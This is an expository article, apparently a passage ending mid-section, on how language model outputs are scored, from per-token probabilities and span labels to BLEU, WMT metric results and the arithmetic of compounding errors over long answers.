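# Per-token versus holistic scoring of language model outputs

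## Units of scoring, from single tokens to whole responses

A large language model learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. It reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Per-token scoring, the most detailed way to score a model's output, gives every token its own value. Holistic scoring gives one judgement on a whole response, such as a mark out of ten, a preference for one response over another, or a pass or fail. Other methods fall between the two and score spans (continuous stretches of text, such as a phrase marked as an error), short factual claims, steps of reasoning, or the items of a grading list.

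### One answer at five levels

Suppose that someone asks a model how to take paracetamol, a common painkiller, and gets this 100-word answer:

Paracetamol is a painkiller that treats headaches, toothache, sore throats and fever. The usual adult dose is one or two 500mg tablets, with or without food. Adults should leave at least four hours between doses and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. They should not combine it with other medicines that contain paracetamol, such as cold and flu remedies. Too much can damage the liver, so anyone who exceeds the limit should get medical advice. Paracetamol should not be used for more than three days unless a doctor advises it. People with liver disease should ask a pharmacist before taking it.

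NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, the patient page of Britain's National Health Service, supports all of this except one word. The limit is eight tablets in 24 hours, not twelve. Here is how the answer fares when the unit of scoring changes and the facts do not:

| Unit | What the scorer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token (one per word, for simplicity) | Labels each of 100 words right or wrong | 99% right |
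| Span | Marks the faulty stretch of text | 1 error |
| Claim | Checks 12 short factual statements | 11 right, 92% |
| Rubric | Grades five equal criteria, one of them a correct daily limit | 4 met, 80% |
| Whole response | Passes or fails the answer on safety | Fail |

All five scorers would mark "twelve" as wrong. The score drops because the same error makes up a hundredth of the tokens, a twelfth of the claims and a fifth of the rubric. The scores in the middle rows also depend on judgment calls. If a checker counts the four complaints in the opening sentence as separate claims, the answer has 15 claims and scores 93%. If the rubric gives the daily limit half of the points, the answer scores 50%.

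Researchers have built test sets on this pattern. In *MEDEC* (2024), each clinical text is either correct or contains one error, and a model has to flag the texts with errors, find the faulty sentence and correct it. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) counts 3,848 texts in that collection, 2,093 of them with an error; treatment and drug errors make up about 15 to 20% of the errors. Text in which models make their own mistakes tends to be messier than text with a planted error. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) pooled 6,461 model responses in which people had marked unsupported content. The responses averaged 97 words, 10.5 of them marked, though the share of marked words varied from 3% in one set of summaries to 47% in another.

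### Token probabilities and token labels

"Per-token scoring" refers to two different operations. The first takes a fixed text, usually written by a person, and records the probability that a model gives to each token in turn. This measures how well the model predicts the text, without checking whether the text is true. The second takes text that the model itself wrote and labels each token, for example as right or wrong. A person or an automated system has to assign these labels by checking the text against a source.

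In the paracetamol answer, a label would single out "twelve", but a probability might not. Many sentences about tablets and hours contain that word, so a model could easily give it a high probability while giving a low one to a true but unusual word elsewhere.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of signal on the same text. The researchers had models write long answers to medical questions, and had another model with web search label the names, dates and similar details as supported or not. They then measured how well each signal separated false details from true ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn false detail gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly drawn true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The token probabilities of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta,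 reached 0.64. Small classifiers trained on labelled tokens reached 0.87, or 0.91 when training also adjusted the underlying model. The labels were imperfect (a human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50). On short trivia answers, token probabilities did better, at 0.81. So a low probability is some evidence of a false statement, but weak evidence in long answers.

### Loss and perplexity

The probability of a long text is the product of many token probabilities, and it quickly becomes too small to handle. Evaluators therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A token's log-probability is zero if the model was certain of it and more negative the less the model expected it. The average of these values over a text, with the sign reversed, is the loss, which also goes by the names cross-entropy and log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For a text of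 N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token N | all earlier tokens)]

perplexity = exp(loss)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5, their losses in base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits. The total is 7 bits, so the average loss is 1.75 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. Most software uses natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, which gives an average loss of 1.21 nats per token and the same perplexity.

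Each probability in the formula is conditional on the tokens that actually came before, even where the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, and a passage that ends by reporting that some unicorns "spoke perfect English". The model gave "spoke" a probability of 0.01% and "perfect" 0.52%, but it gave "English" 66%, because the calculation had already supplied the two unlikely words before it. When a model writes its own answer, no existing text replaces its choices, so once it has written "twelve", every later token is conditional on "twelve".

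Over the whole passage, GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.91 nats per token and a perplexity of 18.3. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257.

### Why the tokenizer matters

Models differ in their tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. Suppose a second model gives the four-token text above the same overall probability, but its tokenizer cuts the text into two longer tokens. The total loss is still 7 bits, but the loss per token is now 3.5 bits and the perplexity is 11.3. The second model therefore looks far worse, although both models predict the text equally well.

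The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an unaccented English letter takes up one. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from a loss in nats:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

If the example text is 16 bytes long, both models score 7 ÷ 16, or 0.44 bits per byte, so they tie again, as they should.

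*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer, although many papers describe it as taking the tokenizer out of the comparison altogether. The paper scores untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. Such models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure would give them equal scores, but on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens got the best score. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits for each token, and the two effects do not cancel. The paper also proves that no measure can have all three of these desirable properties: giving its best score only to the true distribution of text, giving equal scores to equal predictions, and giving equal scores to untrained models. Bits per byte has the first two. It is a sound way to compare how many bits each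 combination of model and tokenizer needs to encode a text, but is less sound for judging which model has learned more.

Perplexity can vary with the evaluation procedure, even when the model and tokenizer stay the same. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports a perplexity of 19.44 for one version of GPT-2 when the evaluator splits a long text into separate chunks, which leaves the first tokens of each chunk with almost no context. With overlapping windows that give most tokens at least 512 tokens of context, the perplexity is 16.44. Sebastian Raschka writes that evaluations must also handle document boundaries the same way and count the same tokens before anyone compares their perplexities.

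### From marked spans to labels

People usually mark spans of text rather than label tokens one at a time, and a rule converts the spans into labels. Huang and Lane label a token or sentence as wrong if any part of it overlaps a marked span. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same overlap rule to fragments marked by a model, and collects several critiques of each output to make the labels more stable.

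Token-level scores then depend on where the span begins and ends. The annotation guide in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) defines a span as the smallest stretch of text that someone would have to replace to make the statement correct, with one error per span. In the paracetamol answer, that is "twelve". Another annotator might reasonably mark "twelve tablets in 24 hours". Measured against the one-word mark, this five-word mark has perfect recall (it covers every wrong word) but a precision of only 0.2 (one marked word in five is wrong). The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.33. At sentence level, the two annotators agree completely. A poor token-level score can therefore mean that a detector missed the error, or only that it marked different boundaries. Huang and Lane list ambiguous boundaries among the method's unsolved problems.

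### Ratings, preferences and LLM judges

A rating places one response on a scale. When human raters place a whole text on a continuous scale, usually from 0 to 100, the procedure is called direct assessment. A pairwise preference records which of two responses to the same request the rater thinks is better. The rater does not have to decide what a 70 means, but the preference does not show whether either response is good. The paracetamol answer would lose to a copy with the right limit and could well beat a vague answer with no errors.

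An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score responses in place of a person. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a rating prompt that lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as criteria and requires a single whole number from 0 to 100, without explanation. The wrong limit mainly affects accuracy. The judge could deduct 5 points for it or 90, and the score alone doesn't show what the judge based it on.

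### How evaluators are themselves evaluated

Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluation method. *PADMÉ* (2026), for instance, runs 25 language models as evaluators three times on 1,000 pairs of transcripts, and reports each model's accuracy and how much its scores vary between runs. More often, researchers compare an evaluator's scores with people's scores. Two statistics used for this comparison measure different things.

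Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's r, the most common measure of it, is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they show no linear relation. Agreement measures whether two raters give the same verdict. A judge that marks every answer exactly 20 points below the human mark correlates perfectly with the human but will still fail answers that the human would pass. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges of answer accuracy against three human annotators. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another, or better.

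Raw agreement has a weakness of its own, which is luck. Suppose that two raters each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 90. That sounds impressive, but two raters who handed out passes at random at that rate would match on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree 90% of the time and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, their chance-corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction. *Rating Roulette* (2025) finds that human judges of chatbot answers in MT-Bench, a widely used test set, agree 83% of the time but have an alpha of only 0.48. The correction matters most when one verdict is rare, as "contains a dangerous error" usually is.

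### Unit, scorer and combination

Every evaluation involves choosing which unit gets a score, who or what assigns it, and how to combine the unit scores into a total. Discussions of fine and coarse scoring often conflate these three choices.

The same scorer, whether a person or an LLM judge, can label single tokens or rate a whole answer. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) sorts automatic scorers into four kinds: comparison with a reference text, arithmetic on the model's probabilities, an LLM judge, and execution, such as running a program against its tests. BLEU, an early metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, belongs to the first kind.

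How unit scores are combined gets less attention than it deserves. Averaging over the 12 claims gives the paracetamol answer 92%, while requiring every claim to be true gives it zero, the same verdict as the whole-response safety check. Weighting falls between the two. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for marking errors in translations, penalizes severe errors more than slight ones. Obeso and colleagues give each detail the score of the token rated most likely to be false, since a detail such as "born in 2002" may be false only in its last digits. Evaluators also combine scores from different scorers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes panels of judges that take a majority vote, average their scores, or give more weight to judges that match human annotators.

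A study that compares an LLM judge's average score over claims with human votes on whole answers changes the unit, the scorer and the combination rule at once. If the two rankings differ, the change of unit may not have contributed.

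## Word-overlap metrics and the studies that checked them against human judges

Automatic scoring of text began in speech recognition, where the correct output is the words the speaker said. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM built recognizers that used a language model to choose between similar-sounding words. In 1977 the group proposed perplexity to measure how hard a recognition task was. Vocabulary size had been a poor guide, since a task with a thousand words is easy if each word nearly determines the next. Perplexity also let the group compare language models without running a recognizer.

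Word error rate scores the transcript itself. A program lines it up with the correct transcript and finds the smallest number of word changes that would turn one into the other:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words in the correct transcript

Every word counts the same, so hearing "a" as "the" costs as much as missing a "not".

### BLEU and ROUGE

A sentence can have many correct translations. Koehn (2011) prints ten different translations of one Chinese sentence and adds that the same translators would produce still more variety if they saw it again the next day. Human judges can allow for this variety, but a round of judging took weeks or months, and developers wanted to know every day whether a change to their system had helped. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") for this purpose in 2002. It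 compares a translation with one or more human-written reference translations.

Human evaluation was also slow in summarization. Chin-Yew Lin, who published ROUGE in 2004, noted that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the field's annual competition would take more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE mainly measures recall, the share of the reference that also appears in the output, because summaries usually fail by leaving things out. BLEU, in contrast, mainly measures precision, the share of the output that also appears in the reference.

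For each n from one to four, BLEU computes the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. This share is called "modified" precision because a repeated n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without that limit, an output of "the" repeated eleven times would have perfect one-word precision against any reference containing "the". If the reference contains "the" three times, the modified precision is 3/11.

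A system could still get high precision by writing only the few words it was sure of. BLEU therefore multiplies by a brevity penalty. The penalty is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − reference length ÷ output length) if it is shorter. With p1 to p4 for the four precisions:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Most people multiply the result by 100.

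### A reversed meaning and a paraphrase

If the reference is the 11-word sentence "The doctor said the patient could leave the hospital on Monday", a system that produces exactly this gets a BLEU score of 100. Another system might insert a negation and produce "The doctor said the patient could not leave the hospital on Monday". Eleven of the 12 words in this output match the reference, as do 9 of 11 two-word runs, 7 of 10 three-word runs and 5 of 9 four-word runs. The output is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty, and its BLEU score is the fourth root of 11/12 × 9/11 × 7/10 × 5/9, or 73 on a 100-point scale.

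The paraphrase "The doctor said the patient was free to go home on Monday" also has 12 words, but only 7 of its single words, 5 of its two-word sequences, 3 of its three-word sequences and 2 of its four-word sequences match, so it scores 36. If an output breaks off after "could leave", all its n-grams match, and its score is just the brevity penalty, exp(1 − 11/7) = 0.56, or 56 on the same scale. The table also includes word error rate and the simplest version of ROUGE, which is the share of the reference's words that the output contains.

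| Output | BLEU (higher is better) | Word error rate (lower is better) | ROUGE, single words (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Negation inserted | 73 | 9% | 100% |
| Broken off after "could leave" | 56 | 36% | 64% |
| Paraphrase | 36 | 45% | 64% |

The translation with the opposite meaning scores higher than the faithful paraphrase on all three metrics, and gets a perfect score on ROUGE. BLEU also depends little on word order. "Leave the hospital on Monday not the doctor said the patient could" contains the same matching runs of words as the negated sentence, so it also scores 73.

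Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out that BLEU's designers built it for large documents with several references, while researchers commonly apply it to single sentences with one reference. More references would raise the paraphrase's score if one of them contained "free to go home". They would do little to lower the negated sentence's score, since "not" affects only the few n-grams that contain it.

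### The first correlation studies

Papineni and colleagues argued for BLEU by showing that its scores agreed with human ratings. They had judges rate translations from Chinese by three programs and two human translators. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for judges who knew both languages. But each correlation was based on only five data points, one for each program or translator. These ranged so widely in quality, from weak 2002 software to professional translators, that almost any sensible metric would put them in roughly the right order.

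The annual machine translation meeting WMT gave researchers more to test. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) describes the 2006 round, in which 14 teams translated between English and French, German or Spanish. The organizers scored the translations with BLEU and also had people rate their fluency (whether the text reads well) and adequacy (whether it keeps the meaning).

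That same year, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They gave two counterexamples. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation run by NIST, the US standards institute, the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped edit it, and good editing moves a text away from the reference's wording about as often as towards it. BLEU also greatly underestimated Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, compared with statistical systems, which learn their phrasing from the same kind of text that the references come from.

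Both counterexamples involve a system that works differently from its competitors. A metric's correlation with human judgments on ten similar systems may therefore not hold for an eleventh that chooses its words differently. Callison-Burch and colleagues also worried that if the field demands higher BLEU scores, researchers will drop ideas that improve translations without raising those scores.

### How one bad system inflates a correlation

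An unusual system can also make a metric look better than it is. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that the usual tests of metrics are highly sensitive to which translations they include, and that outliers often lead to "falsely confident conclusions" about a metric.

Suppose people give four good systems average scores of 70, 71, 72 and 73, and BLEU gives the same systems 33, 31, 32 and 30. The correlation is −0.8, so choosing among them by BLEU would be worse than choosing at random. Adding a broken system that people score at 40 and BLEU at 15 raises the correlation to +0.98. The increase comes entirely from the gap between the broken system and the others, which is obvious without a metric. Developers nearly always choose among systems like the first four, so the higher correlation doesn't make BLEU more useful to them.

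Mathur and colleagues therefore compared pairs of systems to see what happens when researchers accept any metric improvement above some threshold. Researchers may accept a gain when human scores show no significant difference, or dismiss a small gain when human scores do show one. Raising the threshold reduces the first kind of mistake and increases the second.

In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) pooled 14 language pairs to estimate how large a lead in BLEU must be to be meaningful. A lead of 0.87 points has an 80% chance of being a statistically significant difference in BLEU, but only a lead of 3.0 points gives an 80% chance that human scores also differ significantly. A gain of one or two points can therefore be reproducible even though human raters do not confirm it.

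### System-level and segment-level correlation

Researchers can test a metric against human judgments at two levels. System-level correlation compares a metric's average score for each translation system with the average human score. Segment-level correlation compares the scores of individual translations, each usually a sentence or a paragraph. System-level correlation is generally much higher, mostly because averaging reduces the noise in individual scores.

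If system A is truly two points better than system B on every sentence, and the metric's score for each translation has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points, the metric scores A higher on a single sentence about 53% of the time. Averaging over 1,000 sentences shrinks the random error to about 0.6 points for each system, and the metric then scores A higher about 99% of the time. The metric can therefore rank the two systems reliably even though its scores for individual translations are nearly worthless.

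The calculation assumes that errors are random and cancel out, but some are systematic. If one system paraphrases more than another, BLEU consistently undervalues it, and a larger test set only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Averaging over languages introduces another systematic error. *XQ-MEval* (2026) built translations of controlled quality in several languages, tested nine metrics on them, and found that the metrics scored comparable quality differently from one language to another, so that a plain average across languages was inconsistent with human judgment.

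A developer choosing between two systems needs the system-level correlation, but even a high one is almost no help to a hospital deciding whether to give a patient a particular translation. The hospital needs the segment-level correlation.

### Learned metrics

One fix was to compare meanings instead of words. Neural language models represent each word in its context as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar uses get similar lists. BERTScore and YiSi-1 use the similarity of embeddings to match words in a translation to words in the reference, so a translation that has "go" where the reference has "leave" can get partial credit.

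COMET learns from human ratings. Its 2022 version, as Lavie and colleagues describe it, turns the source text, the translation and the reference into embeddings and predicts a single quality score from them. Its training data are largely direct assessments that WMT collected from 2017 to 2019. A related metric, COMETKiwi, doesn't use a reference. Another, xCOMET, marks error spans as well as giving a score.

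Developers of a learned metric don't have to decide in advance how much a missing "not" should lower the score. The size of the penalty is learned from the ratings, which don't record which words caused a low score.

Developers also began optimizing translation systems for learned metrics. A system can generate many candidates and keep the one that a metric scores highest, or use the metric as a reward during training. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favor systems that re-rank their output this way, and says that the human ranking would replace it.

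Lavie and colleagues measured the effect of tuning systems on a metric by removing every system that might have been tuned that way. COMET's system-level agreement with human judges rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769. BLEU had the advantage on the full set because hardly anyone optimizes for it any more.

### The WMT results of 2025 and 2026

The WMT metrics task is the largest regular check of automatic scores against human ones. In 2025 it covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each and 48 automatic scorers. For 14 of the pairs, annotators marked error spans and then scored the whole translation from 0 to 100. For the other two they used MQM, which computes the score from the marked errors.

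The organizers use soft pairwise accuracy at the system level. It compares systems two at a time and rewards a scorer for agreeing with human judges on which is better, with the same degree of statistical certainty. At the segment level, in 2025, they counted how often a scorer ranked two translations of the same text in the same order as human judges did, with an allowance for ties.

The 2026 figures come from *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Tencent Hunyuan Team that reproduces part of the official results for eight translation directions. The new segment-level measure is the correlation between the score differences that people and scorers assign to pairs of translations, so figures are comparable down each column but not between years.

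| Scorer | Type | 2025 system | 2025 segment | 2026 system | 2026 segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Overlap of character runs | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on word pieces | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Learned, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
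| LLM judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | Prompted model, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

The 2025 results surprised the organizers. LLM judges were the best at ranking systems, but they did worse on single translations than metrics that do little more than count matching strings. Claude 4, second among the LLM judges at the system level with 0.833, scored only 0.352 on segments. Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: they had chosen difficult texts, the segments were paragraphs instead of sentences, there were fewer segments, and the languages were more varied. They also checked whether their system-level statistic explained the old metrics' strong results, but an older statistic gave nearly the same ranking, and they did not find the cause.

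By 2026 the best LLM judges led at both levels, and by a wide margin on segments. Better models are one likely reason, but the human rating method and the measure had also changed. WMT26 (2026) describes its annotation as contrastive, and its measure gives credit for getting the size of a difference right, whereas the 2025 measure counted only the order. Nobody has rerun the 2025 judges under the 2026 rules, so it is hard to say how much of the reversal is due to the models.

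In *Hy-MT3*'s results table, an LLM judge built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, scored 0.884 at the system level and 0.510 at the segment level, below chrF on both. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that all LLM-based scorers clearly beat the conventional metrics. Model size does not fully explain the judge's low scores, since *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters outdo both neural metrics and fine-tuned models at the system level. Those models were given one prompt that asks for a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation.

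*Hy-MT3* also introduces Tencent's own scorer, TransRubric, which has an LLM judge list each error with its type and severity before giving a score out of 100. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, TransRubric reached 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems, compared with 0.736 and 0.924 for the WMT entry that used the same model. The differences are small and in opposite directions. The comparison is also not a clean test of listing errors against scoring the translation as a whole, because the Gemini entry's scores may have come from error lists too. WMT26 automatically converts the error lists from its span-marking task into scores.

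### Dependence on the reference

Overlap metrics depend on the quality of the reference translation. In three of the 2025 language pairs, human raters ranked the professional reference in the middle of the field. For English to Russian, it placed between 9th and 11th out of 19. Lavie and colleagues compared these pairs with five where the reference ranked first. On the pairs with weaker references, system-level agreement with human raters was about 0.15 lower for BLEU and chrF, and 0.04 lower for COMET. Most of the LLM judges, which never saw the reference, did better on those pairs, by as much as 0.20, though the languages were different and may have been easier to judge for other reasons.

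This weakness will matter more as machine translation improves, because a metric that measures closeness to a human translation has to penalize a machine translation that is better than the human one.

The 2025 task also included translations that had failed completely, which the organizers defined as those with a human score below 10 out of 100. Many were in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters where the task called for Cyrillic. For each scorer, the organizers picked the cut-off that best separated failed translations from the rest. chrF was among the best scorers of single translations by the overall measure, but it detected failed ones very poorly. On Serbian, its F1 score was 17%, compared with 42% for COMET, 73% for Claude 4 and 86% for a second human annotator.

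### The limits of a coarse human standard

That last result is possible because a correlation is an average over all translations, so rare errors barely affect it. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 15 points for ordinary reasons, but one translation in 100 reverses the meaning of its source, and people deduct a further 60 points for this. A metric that matches the human scores exactly, except that it deducts nothing for reversals, will still have a correlation of 0.93 with them. If the reversals are spread evenly over the competing systems, the metric will also rank the systems in the same order as people do.

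The example assumes that the raters notice the extra "not". If they miss it, a metric that also misses it has a correlation of 1 with their scores, and a metric that catches it has a lower correlation, because a correlation study treats every departure from the human score as the metric's mistake. Human scores also vary widely between raters. In Tencent's test, the scores ten annotators gave the same translation had an average standard deviation of nearly 16 points.

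A coarse rating can also be predicted for the wrong reasons. The 2025 task included a control called sentinel-cand, which received only the translation, without the source or the reference, so it could assess whether the text read well but not whether it was translated correctly. On segments it scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.489. A second control, which received only the source text, scored 0.193. The segment-level measure evidently rewards fluency in part. Correct translations tend to be fluent, but the negated sentence about the hospital is fluent too.

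Agreement with human judges on whole-text scores cannot show that a scorer found the right errors. WMT26, for example, converts marked errors into a score by starting from 100 and subtracting 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. If a translation's only fault is a reversed negation, and a human annotator marks it as major, the score is 90. A scorer that misses the reversed negation and marks a harmless phrase as a major error also arrives at 90.

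Only a comparison of the marks themselves would expose this, and WMT runs one as a separate task. In 2025, all of the entrants used LLMs to mark errors. Lavie and colleagues found that these systems were still much worse than human annotators at locating errors and judging their severity, and that results varied widely between language pairs.

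## The arithmetic from per-token accuracy to whole-answer success

Fine and coarse scores can disagree even when nobody has made a scoring mistake, because small error rates multiply over a long answer. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, and that an error on one token makes errors on other tokens neither more nor less likely. Two tokens are then both right with probability p × p, and for an answer of L tokens:

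probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

A model that gets 99% of its tokens right therefore produces a flawless 100-token answer only 37% of the time.

| Chance that a token is right | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An accuracy of 99.9% over 1,000 tokens also gives 37%, because both cases average one error per answer. When the error rate e is small, p^L is close to exp(−e × L), so the chance of a flawless answer depends almost entirely on e × L, the expected number of errors.

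The formula also means that whole-answer scoring magnifies differences between good models and hides differences between poor ones. Over 100 tokens, raising token accuracy from 98% to 99% increases the share of flawless answers from 13% to 37%. Over ten tokens, raising it from 50% to 60% increases that share only from 0.1% to 0.6%.

In 2011 Christopher Manning pointed out that part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on, got about 97.3% of tokens right but only 56% of whole sentences. The formula gives 56% for a sentence of 21 tokens, a normal length in a newspaper. According to UT Austin lecture slides summarizing Manning's analysis of the remaining errors, the right label was unclear or the reference label was inconsistent or wrong in 58% of them. If all of those counted as right, token accuracy would rise only to 98.9%, but the formula would put sentence accuracy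 at 79%. Faulty references therefore lower a whole-answer score far more than a per-token score.

### When errors are not independent

If 1% of the tokens in 100 answers of 100 tokens each are wrong, there are 100 errors. If each answer contains one error, no answer is right. If all the errors fall in one answer, the other 99 are right. If they fall at random, about 37 answers are right. Token accuracy is 99% in all three cases, so it is a poor guide to whole-answer success unless we also know how the errors cluster.

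Some clustering of errors comes from differences between questions. If a model gets every token right in half of its 100-token answers and averages 98% of tokens right in the other half, its overall average is still 99%, but 57% of its answers are flawless.

Teacher-forced probabilities give an exact version of the formula without assuming independence, because each one is conditioned on the earlier tokens. For one question and one reference answer, their product, or exp(−L × loss), is the chance that the model writes the reference word for word when sampling from those probabilities.

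That chance often matters little, because many tokens have acceptable alternatives. In the unicorn passage, plenty of words other than "spoke" would have continued the sentence just as well. A sum has only one right answer, so the probability of the reference is a much better guide to success.

Early mistakes can also cause later ones. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so it should be easy to get right whatever comes before it. Yet in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), two models often got it wrong after writing the earlier digits themselves, and did better when given the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that a model that has started a wrong answer may keep making mistakes.

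### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, uses the formula to argue that autoregressive models, which write one token after another, cannot be reliable over long outputs. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that each new token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If these errors are independent, the chance of staying inside the set falls exponentially with length. LeCun instead proposes a system that first plans its answer, by optimizing an internal representation of it, and then turns the plan into text. He was still making the case in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

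LeCun counts a token as an error only if it takes the output outside the set of reasonable answers, so a token can differ from the reference without being an error. This means that a model's loss doesn't give its error rate. LeCun also calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. Under those assumptions, the chance of a correct output halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate and about every 700 at 0.1%. Miranda's alternative is a two-state process, on track or off track, with some chance of getting back on track at each step.

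Suppose each token has a 1% chance of knocking a sound answer off track and a 10% chance of bringing an off-track answer back. The chance of being on track then settles at 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or 91%, however long the output gets. LeCun's formula gives 37% after 100 tokens and practically zero after 1,000. Miranda proposes fitting both models to data on success and length, especially for systems with a checker to catch bad steps, but reports no results.

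Whether recovering from an error helps depends on what the evaluator scores. A solution that corrects an error and ends with the right number passes a check of the final answer, but a medical answer that says "twelve tablets" and corrects itself two sentences later may still harm a reader who stopped before the correction.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of a uniform error rate. They divide an output of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and the rest, which grammar and context make easy to predict:

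probability correct ≈ (1 − key error rate)^k × (1 − other error rate)^(n − k)

If only 20 key tokens in a 1,000-token answer can be wrong, each with a 1% error rate, the whole answer is correct 82% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, it would be correct 0.004% of the time.

How fast reliability falls with length then depends on how k grows. If k stops growing, reliability levels off. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay. But Arbuzov and colleagues' main cited measurement is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is the same at every length, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential, only slower. A 1,000-token answer would have 90 key tokens, and a 1% error rate on each would leave about a 40% chance that the whole answer is correct. The 9%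 figure therefore doesn't establish the paper's central hypothesis that k grows more slowly than n.

Sampling several solutions and taking the majority answer raised accuracy on a set of school math problems by 17.9 points, which can happen even when errors compound. If each solution is right 37% of the time and the wrong ones end in many different numbers, the right number will usually be the most common. The authors are therefore wrong to argue that compounding errors could not produce such a gain. They do say that their framework is a synthesis, and that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

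*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) starts from LeCun's premise that a model cannot undo an early mistake by itself, and uses it as the basis for a method that corrects output segment by segment.

### Experiments with long tasks

Turned around, the formula gives the length of task that a model can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define a model's horizon as the number of steps at which its chance of having made no mistake falls to s:

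horizon = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

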